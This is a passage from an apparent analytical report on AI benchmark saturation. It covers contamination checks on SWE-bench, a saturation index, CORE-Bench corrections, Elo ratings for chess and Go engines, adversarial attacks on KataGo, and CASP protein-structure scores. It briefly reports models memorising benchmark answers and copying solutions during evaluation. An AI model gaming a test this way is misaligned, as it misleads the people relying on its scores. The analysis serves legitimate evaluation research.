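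Even this case isn't clear-cut, because a human expert on Django might also have remembered the parameter, and knowing a library well is part of being a good programmer. But the model was supposed to be fixing the code as it stood before the change, and remembering the eventual fix doesn't help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

In mathematics, errors in the answer key can expose leaked answers more directly. The answer to a FrontierMath problem is usually a specific number or formula, so a system would almost never match a wrong answer in the key by chance. If it repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers, either the key was leaked to it or it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the problems. Test designers could deliberately put a few wrong answers in the key to detect leaks, though this would slightly lower the test's ceiling.

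### Measuring whether the leaders are too close

Whether a test still separates the best systems depends on how large the gaps between their scores are compared with the noise. A score of $s$ on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is about one percentage point for a score of 90% on 1,000 questions.

Akhtar and colleagues turn this into an index of saturation. They take the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide it by the standard error of the difference:

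$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m}+\dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the five leaders are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Its labels are "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01, "moderate" from 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

Here $m$ is the effective number of questions. In elementary statistics it would equal $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues set it to $\sqrt{n}$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Using $n$ would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and therefore very low values of the index.

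The choice of $m$ greatly affects the index. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 89%. With $m=\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$, the standard error of the difference is 7.4 points, $R$ is 0.41 and the index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation. With $m=1000$, the standard error is 1.3 points, $R$ is 2.29 and the index is about 0.005, which counts as very low.

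Switching from $\sqrt{n}$ to $n$ multiplies $R^2$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so it raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$. That makes it easy to redo the five examples that Akhtar and colleagues work through:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index with $m=\sqrt{n}$ | Index with $m=n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
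| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

The order stays the same, but every label changes. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern in their sensitivity check on all 60 benchmarks. Between $m=\sqrt{n}$ and $m=n$, the rank correlation is 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep their label. Setting $m$ to 1, which ignores test size, gives a correlation of 0.88 with the default and leaves 23.3% of the labels unchanged. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth leaves 48.3% unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues say that the ordering is stable and that most changes are to a neighbouring label. The correlations support the first claim, but three of the five examples in the table move by two labels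 or more.

Neither setting is clearly right. Using the full $n$ accounts only for chance in which questions the test contains, not for differences between laboratories in prompts, software and scoring, which can be larger. But there is no statistical reason for those differences to make 1,000 questions equivalent to 32, or 10,000 to 100.

Both versions also treat the models' scores as independent, although the models answer the same questions. In the example of 92% and 89%, the two models fail 80 and 110 questions. If the lower-scoring model fails the same 80 questions as the higher-scoring one plus 30 more, their results differ only on those 30. The gap is then about 5.5 standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence of a real difference. If they fail entirely different questions, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. Telling these cases apart requires question-by-question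 results, which a leaderboard of total scores doesn't provide.

The labels also fit poorly with the paper's own significance test, which counts two scores as different only if $R$ exceeds 1.96. That threshold corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so the leading models can be statistically indistinguishable on a benchmark with "low" saturation. For example, $R$ is 1.23 with the default setting on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, yet Akhtar and colleagues describe the benchmark as still separating models strongly.

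The index measures only whether the leading models are indistinguishable. It doesn't test the second condition for saturation, that they are near the ceiling, because it uses the best score to date as the ceiling, so the top model is always there by construction. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples although its leaders score only about 79%, and the authors think it is probably a case of stagnation.

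### Which benchmarks saturate

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers wrote about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, added some from widely cited papers, and filled gaps with others, such as tests in several languages. A group of 23 researchers recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks.

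With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This count depends heavily on $m$. With $m=n$, a test of 1,000 questions would need a default index of about 0.99 to stay in the "high" group. The 29 are best described as benchmarks whose top models score close together by a lenient standard.

Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers keep optimising against the same fixed target until their scores converge, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Older tests were also written for weaker systems, which would produce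 the same pattern without any optimising.

The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This result follows partly from the formula, because a larger $n$ gives a lower index for any given pair of scores. Writing more questions is still good advice, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

According to the paper's summary, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The detailed analysis is more cautious because the groups differed significantly in age. Multilingual tests looked resistant to saturation at first, but they were on average 16 months newer than English-only tests. Saturation did not clearly differ between multiple-choice and open-ended tests, or between tests with and without templated questions. Citation counts were not significantly related to saturation after the researchers adjusted for age.

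Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the test questions private had no protective effect, and they list the belief that it helps among the myths their study refutes. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could miss even a large effect. Questions are kept private to stop developers from training on the answers. Five honest laboratories at about the same level will score close together whether the test is private or public.

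### Earned and unearned saturation

When scores do reach the ceiling, the systems may have learned the skill, or they may have learned the test. Learning the test can happen through leaked answers, which reach a system in its training data or in files it can open during the test. It can also happen through targeted training, which prepares a system for one test or type of task and can raise the score without improving other skills. The three possibilities lead to different predictions:

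| Check | Real skill | Leaked answers | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the solution from a hint or task number | fails | often succeeds | fails |
| New questions of the same type and difficulty | score holds | score drops | score mostly holds |
| Same skill in another field or format | score mostly holds | score drops | score drops |
| Questions with a wrong key | loses the point | often gets the point | usually loses the point |

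In practice, a system may have memorised some answers and be able to work out the rest. The most useful checks therefore measure how many points the leaked answers add to the score.

OpenAI ran the first check on SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the description, official solution and tests for each problem, and up to 15 turns to draw the same information out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash without giving too much away. Another model rated how much each reply revealed, and staff read the worst cases. All three tested models had memorised at least some problems. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

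This shows that answers had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI reports evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how many points. A model that can't recite the answers may still have benefited from seeing them, just as, OpenAI notes, students who saw an exam in advance have an advantage even if they can't recite it. The same memory check found fewer and milder leaks on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution, but Artificial Analysis later caught models copying solutions while they were taking the test. A memory check would not detect that copying, so someone has to read the record of what the system did.

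Comparing solution dates with training dates is a cleaner check, because a system can't have learned a solution in training before anyone had written it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. There is no answer key to leak or get wrong, although someone could still make a mistake translating a conjecture into Lean. People or machines have since solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI reports that, as of October 2026, every model it had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than the first of these solutions.

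Most benchmarks can't consist of unsolved problems, so the best option for them is to write new questions and see whether the score holds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. On its hardest level, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code running, then answer questions about the output.

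CORE-Bench had apparently reached its ceiling. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the benchmark's team, describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini got much better results from Claude Opus 4.5 by changing its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. After correcting a few grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved.

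Nadgir and colleagues then read the agents' logs. They found 15 errors in the 45 tasks, such as wrong answers and unsolvable questions. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, where an agent might read the answer from an existing file without running anything. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these problems. The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, bringing the total to 39. One agent then scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, a difference of one task. Accuracy was still close to the ceiling, so shortcuts can't have been the main reason for the high scores.

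They also assembled 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had left out, such as physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agents took both tests. By simple averages of the published scores, they got 94% on the corrected benchmark and 91% on the new tasks. This is good evidence against a large effect from training aimed at the original tasks, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one. For an agent that solved 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 97%. The researchers also removed five tasks and regraded another after reviewing the agents' failures, and reviewing only failures tends to raise scores.

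### What a saturated test can still measure

Nadgir and colleagues object to the habit of discarding a benchmark as soon as accuracy levels off. On the corrected CORE-Bench, agents with nearly the same accuracy still differed in other ways, including cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and a more intensive setting of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. Developers could make an agent ten times cheaper without changing the accuracy curve.

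The scaffold mattered even more than the failures at the top suggest. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but only 51.3% with the one built by the benchmark's designers. A flat score from a single scaffold may therefore reflect the software around the model. Equal scores can also hide different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

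Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one of its three scaffolds, and so did GPT-5.4. If each task has a legitimate solution that passes, no task rejects every correct solution, and the ceiling is 100%. Designers of other benchmarks could pool results in the same way to find tasks that no system passes, and audit those first.

Agents also judged their own performance poorly. The researchers ran five agents five more times and asked them after each task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and none was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. More reliable confidence ratings would help people decide which results to check by hand, but accuracy scores don't measure that improvement.

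Five of the researchers also tested whether an agent that does well on the benchmark helps people do the same work. They tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without any generative AI. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. The real difference may be larger, because five of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The participants were co-authors and knew when they had help. The study measured how fast they finished but not whether their results were correct, because there were no independently verified results to compare with theirs.

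## Chess and Go ratings

Chess and Go programs play each other, and a formula converts the results into Elo ratings, which have no upper limit, unlike exam percentages. The ratings of strong programs still level off, but only some of the reasons are the same as for exam scores.

### What a rating means

The formula assumes that a single positive number, $\gamma$, describes each player's strength, and that two players share the points in proportion to their strengths. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If A is ten times as strong as B, A should collect ten points for every one of B's. The Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, $R = 400\log_{10}\gamma$, so if A's rating is $d$ points higher than B's, A's expected share of the points is

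$$E=\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A player rated the same as the opponent has an expected score of 50%. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%, a 400-point lead to 91% and an 800-point lead to 99%. This is the item-response curve again, with an opponent in place of a task and the opponent's rating as the difficulty. Only differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction.

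Turning the formula round gives the lead that corresponds to a share $s$ of the points:

$$d = 400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A share of 50.5% is a lead of only about 3.5 points. A share of 100% has no finite answer.

### Draws and perfect play

The rating formula sets no maximum, but an opponent that is hard to beat limits how large a lead anyone can show over it. Suppose an engine loses at most one game in a hundred against any opponent and draws the rest. Nobody can score more than 50.5% against it, so in direct play even a perfect player would appear only 3.5 points better. If the engine lost a tenth of its games, the largest possible lead would be 35 points, and if it lost half, 191.

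Chess is now close to the first case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) cites the common belief that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The site Next Chess Move tests successive versions of the chess engine Stockfish, and its page *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) includes a statistical model of the engine's games. When Stockfish rates a middlegame position as exactly level, the model predicts a draw 98.7% of the time. If one engine won every game that wasn't drawn, its rating lead would still be less than 5 points.

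Draws also make leads in different games hard to compare. Silver and colleagues' program AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. By the formula, AlphaZero's lead was about 100 points in chess and 400 in shogi, although it lost games only in shogi.

Engine testers get round the problem by starting games from openings that favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so neither gains from the imbalance. The Stockfish model shows why this works. With rounded constants, the chance that a side wins from an advantage of $x$ pawns is

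$$p_{\text{win}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{5(1-x)}},$$

where the model defines a pawn as the advantage that wins half the time. Suppose one engine is better by the equivalent of a tenth of a pawn. From level openings it wins 1.1% of its games and loses 0.4%, which is a lead of about 2 points. If every opening instead gives one side an extra pawn, the better engine wins 62% of its games with the advantage and the weaker engine wins 38% of its own. Nearly all the other games are draws. The better engine scores 56%, a lead of about 43 points, even though the difference in skill is the same.

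Stefan Pohl, who runs large engine tournaments, publishes sets of such "Anti Draw" openings and says that Fishtest, the Stockfish project's testing system, formerly used one of them. The project's release notes list gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16 over version 15, up to 20 for Stockfish 17.1 over its predecessor, up to 46 for Stockfish 18 over version 17, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19 over version 18. These figures show little sign of a plateau. But if they were measured from lopsided openings, the gain from ordinary ones could be only a few points.

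The measured gain also depends on how testers count games. In a run of 20,000 games from unbalanced openings, Next Chess Move recorded 8,183 wins, 2,260 losses and 9,557 draws for the newer engine, a lead of 106 rating points. Counting each pair of games as a single contest gives a lead of 232 points from the same results.

The pairs also show that the engines don't play perfectly. If both did, each opening would have the same outcome whichever engine had the better side, and every pair would be tied. In this run, 6,466 of the 10,000 pairs (about 65%) were not tied, so at least one engine must have made a mistake that changed a result in each of those pairs. Chess engines still have room to improve, though from ordinary openings their mistakes are seldom large enough to lose a game.

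### AlphaGo Zero's curve

AlphaGo was a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. A neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. A search then uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays itself this way, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winners. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

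DeepMind rated its programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | trained for 40 days from random play |

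The World Economic Forum (2017) put the rating of the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. Taken literally, the gap between his rating and AlphaGo Zero's means he would win about one game in 5,000 against it. Nobody has played those games, so the figure is inferred from a chain of results between programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, which they attribute to "self-play bias".

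It is hard to estimate the size of a rating lead from a one-sided match. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A 600-point lead would produce such a sweep about 4% of the time, so the true lead was probably larger, but the score doesn't show how much larger. Closer matches give better estimates. The 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points, fairly close to the 327 in the table.

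AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed during training. The three-day version passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, the 40-day version took 21 days to pass AlphaGo Master, which was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. The remaining 19 days added only about 327 points. This comparison is rough because the two versions used networks of different sizes and DeepMind allowed less thinking time when it measured ratings during training.

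AlphaGo Zero's rating could have leveled off even if the program was still far from perfect play. The training schedule had cut the size of each adjustment to the network by a factor of 100 by the time a fifth of the updates were complete, which may have slowed learning. The network may also have been too small to represent what it still had to learn. In a separate experiment, two changes to AlphaGo's network design added about 600 rating points each, so a new design can surpass the rating at which an earlier one levels off.

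AlphaZero's Go results give better evidence. It played 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero and won 60. White won 52 of the games and Black won 48. White receives a fixed number of points for moving second, including a half point that prevents ties, so one colour must have a winning strategy from the start, although nobody knows which. Whichever it is, that colour lost at least 48 of the games, and each of those losses contained a decisive mistake. Both programs were far above human level, yet a perfect player could have won those games from the losing side.

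### When the limit is known

In a few games, researchers know how well it is possible to play. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved checkers. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and a program that follows their solution never loses. But a program that sets more traps might score better against weak players and earn a higher rating.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and his colleagues came close to solving two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker. They computed a strategy against which even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

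That figure is the strategy's exploitability, the most any opponent can gain against it beyond what perfect play would allow. Exploitability measures distance from perfect play directly, whereas a rating measures only results against the opponents a player has faced. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that nobody can compute it exactly for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers can only train an attacker and see how often it wins, which shows that a program is at least that exploitable.

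### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

Wang and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. An attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to anticipate its moves. Unlike in self-play, only the attacker learned.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

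So the researchers trained another attacker, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. With 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

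The attacker loses even to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Elo ratings can't represent these results. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its losses to amateurs imply one thousands of points below. No single measure of strength can fit results that form a circle, and here KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. An earlier theory held that such circles become rarer in games like Go as players improve, so the researchers did not expect one this large among such strong players.

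KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

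| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known trick positions, network of December 2023 | a new trick based on giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | the final attacker from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
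| Vision transformer | a variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, though some made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. In the arms race, KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already faced, but it didn't learn the general idea. Small changes to the shape of the ring could defeat it again, while people find the variants about equally easy to handle. Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that would exploit a weakness they all share.

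Ordinary ratings fail to reveal such weaknesses for the same reason. Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited this one before them, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. A program's rating against normal opponents could therefore level off while the program still makes an elementary mistake. KataGo's rating is still good evidence that it beats people who play ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these results don't establish how common such weaknesses are elsewhere.

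### From one game to sixty

Once its programs were far ahead of every human, DeepMind had little reason to pursue a higher Go rating, and it applied the method to other games.

| System | Games | Knowledge supplied | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Go | rules, human games, hand-designed features | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | rules and the board's symmetries | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
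| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | rules | beat leading programs in all three |
| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games | no rules for its search | matched or slightly exceeded AlphaZero; set a new record on Atari |

AlphaZero used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Starting from random play, it passed Stockfish at chess after four hours, Elmo at shogi in under two and AlphaGo Lee at Go after eight, with thousands of specialised chips generating its practice games. The strongest earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on rules of thumb that people had refined over many years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. Its results in Go were less decisive, because DeepMind compared it with the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and did not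 try to match the one trained for 40.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed another piece of human help. AlphaZero needs the rules to work out which position follows each move in its search, while MuZero learns a model to do this. The model predicts only what the search uses, such as good next moves, the points they would earn and the likely final result, and doesn't reproduce the board or screen.

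MuZero's median score on Atari was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of the 57 games. Extra search helped less than it did in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulated continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may be the cause. If so, this plateau comes from the method, and a more accurate model could end it.

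DeepMind reused the same training method across board games but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that beat Stockfish had learned nothing about Go. MuZero also had to learn each game from its own experience. *Learning to Play* concludes that the differences between chess, shogi and Go don't require different kinds of program, but this conclusion applies to the training method, not to any single trained system.

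All 60 games also suit the method because they have clear scores and a computer can easily play them as often as necessary. For Atari, MuZero used 20 billion frames of play, more than ten years at 60 frames a second. Schrittwieser and colleagues left adding chance events to the learned model for future work, and their method doesn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. Success across these games is evidence that developers can reuse the method where practice is easy to repeat and success is easy to score, but it is only a small part of the evidence needed to show that adding domains keeps overall progress going.

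AlphaGo's rise also undermines the argument that a steep rise in scores means general AI is near. In an online debate about how soon general AI might arrive, one participant said that AlphaGo's rating had probably grown faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The participant added that nobody regards that rating as a measure of general intelligence, and that if it were one, general AI would have arrived in 2015.

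The comparison with Moore's law has no definite result, because the growth rate depends on the scale, as it did for latent ability. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose by about 65%, from 3,144 to 5,185, while strength $\gamma$ grew by a factor of about 127,000.

The participant thought most benchmarks for language models also measure narrow skills. AlphaGo's results can't show whether this is true, because AlphaGo had only one skill to test.

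## Protein-structure accuracy

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends on that shape. To measure the shape, a laboratory may have to purify the protein, grow crystals of it and work out the atoms' positions from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Prediction programs start from the amino acid sequence instead. Researchers can compare each prediction with a measured structure, so accuracy has a fixed maximum, unlike a chess rating.

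### CASP and GDT_TS

The main test of these programs is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). John Moult and others founded it in 1994 (*Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*), and it has taken place every two years since. The organisers ask laboratories for structures that are not yet public and release only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors score. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose targets that are difficult for current methods, so a newly solved structure picked at random is usually easier to predict.

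Because the answers aren't public, teams can't train on them or look them up, as models did with some programming benchmarks. But every round has new targets, so the average score can change just because the targets got easier or harder.

The assessors' best-known score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage $P_d$ of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) The score is the mean over four distances:

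$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}.$$

If 80% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 97% within 4 and 99% within 8, the score is 91.5.

The score doesn't change if an error shrinks from 0.9 ångströms to 0.2, or from 90 to 9. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter variant, GDT_HA, which uses distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If half the amino acids in the example are within 0.5 ångströms, GDT_HA is 79, so a prediction that looks almost perfect on the first score still has clear room to improve on this one.

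### The hard targets and AlphaFold

CASP used to separate targets with a template (a related protein of known structure) from harder targets without one. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow gains from the mid-1990s to 2016, mostly on moderately difficult proteins, while the difficult ones remained intractable. There were isolated successes. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* presents one from CASP6 in 2004, a template-free prediction that came within 1.5 ångströms of the crystal structure.

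Later progress relied heavily on comparing related proteins from different species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. Pairs that change together are therefore probably close in the structure, and a neural network can learn to use thousands of these pairs at once.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted protein structures well enough to win CASP13 in 2018. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, the researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi reported a "broad sense of existential angst" among his colleagues. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts the accuracy of the first AlphaFold and other early systems at up to 60%, and that of AlphaFold 2, which came two years later, at almost 90%.

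AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets at CASP14 in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next-best predictions scored below 60. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said its developers had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* says that nearly two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures.

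Scores then leveled off again. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, compared the best prediction for each target in the last three CASP rounds. Scores rose slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all by 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 in the meantime. Since 2022, CASP has had no separate category for targets without templates, because having a template had stopped making much difference.

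### Two plateaus with different causes

Before 2018, progress on hard targets had stagnated well below the maximum score, until a new method ended the plateau. Since 2020, single-chain scores have been close to the maximum. The flatness of a curve alone doesn't show whether scores have stalled below the maximum or nearly reached it.

By 2016, there was some evidence that a protein's sequence contains enough information to predict a difficult structure. Many proteins fold into the same shape in a test tube with nothing to guide them, and at least one prediction made without a template had come close to the correct structure. But this evidence came from biochemistry and a single prediction, and an observer could have concluded the opposite from the trend in the scores.

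Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the later plateau to experimental uncertainty, arguing that predictions for most proteins probably already match experiment as closely as that uncertainty allows. They point to the 2024 results, in which the highest-scoring group, the AlphaFold 3 server and a server running AlphaFold 2 had similar median scores and differed mainly in how many targets they got badly wrong. AlphaFold 2 trailed AlphaFold 3 by more than ten points on seven targets. This pattern fits the idea that only bad predictions had room to improve. But most of the strong entries were built around AlphaFold, so they could also share a limit that comes from its design.

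Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that predictions agree better with structures that laboratories measured at higher resolution, and worse with structures whose geometry breaks known physical and chemical rules. This suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the measurements, though the pattern could also arise because large or flexible proteins are harder both to measure and to predict. In 2024 the predictions were also good enough for an assessor to suggest possible corrections to three of the measured structures.

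The most direct way to find the ceiling on accuracy scores is to measure the same molecule twice and score one measurement against the other. CASP16 had two such measurements for one unusual target, the water and ions around an RNA molecule. The predictions matched the experiments considerably less well than the experiments matched each other. This suggests stagnation, or at least an unsolved problem, although details of the experiments may explain part of the gap.

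### Why a perfect prediction can lose points

Measured positions contain errors. If a fifth of them are off by between 1 and 2 ångströms, a perfect prediction gets 80% at the smallest distance cutoff and 100% at the others, for an average score of 95. Predictions can also differ from measurements because neighbouring copies of the protein in a crystal can push a surface loop out of its usual position, and a program that receives only the sequence has no information about how the crystal packed.

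Many proteins also have more than one working shape. Suppose a tenth of the chain forms a loop that can swing by more than 8 ångströms. If the experiment recorded the loop in one position and the program predicted the other, an otherwise perfect prediction scores 90. The measured structure is correct, unlike a faulty answer key, but the prediction may be correct too.

Structures from NMR spectroscopy, which studies proteins in solution, almost always agree less well with predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that flexibility plays a part.

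Large proteins also lose points because the score depends on lining up the whole prediction with the measured structure. If a protein has two equal, rigid halves joined by a hinge, and a program predicts both halves perfectly but gets the angle badly wrong, only one half at a time will line up, and the score may be little more than 50. The assessors therefore score some proteins in pieces, called evaluation units. They keep neighbouring parts together only if most groups predicted the arrangement correctly, so splitting could hide real errors. The effect in 2024 was probably small, because 42 of the 54 units in the organisers' comparison were whole proteins and almost all the joints between the other pieces were probably flexible.

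### Single chains that still went wrong

Target size was the biggest factor in low scores. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 21 evaluation units whose best score was below 90, and all but three came from targets of at least 500 amino acids. Over the 2020, 2022 and 2024 rounds, membrane proteins were no harder than others, though only 15 units came from them. Viral proteins scored only slightly lower overall but accounted for some of the worst results. CASP15, the 2022 round, had more poor scores than CASP16, the 2024 round.

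In CASP16, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. Yuan and colleagues looked for the units that most groups nevertheless handled badly for their size:

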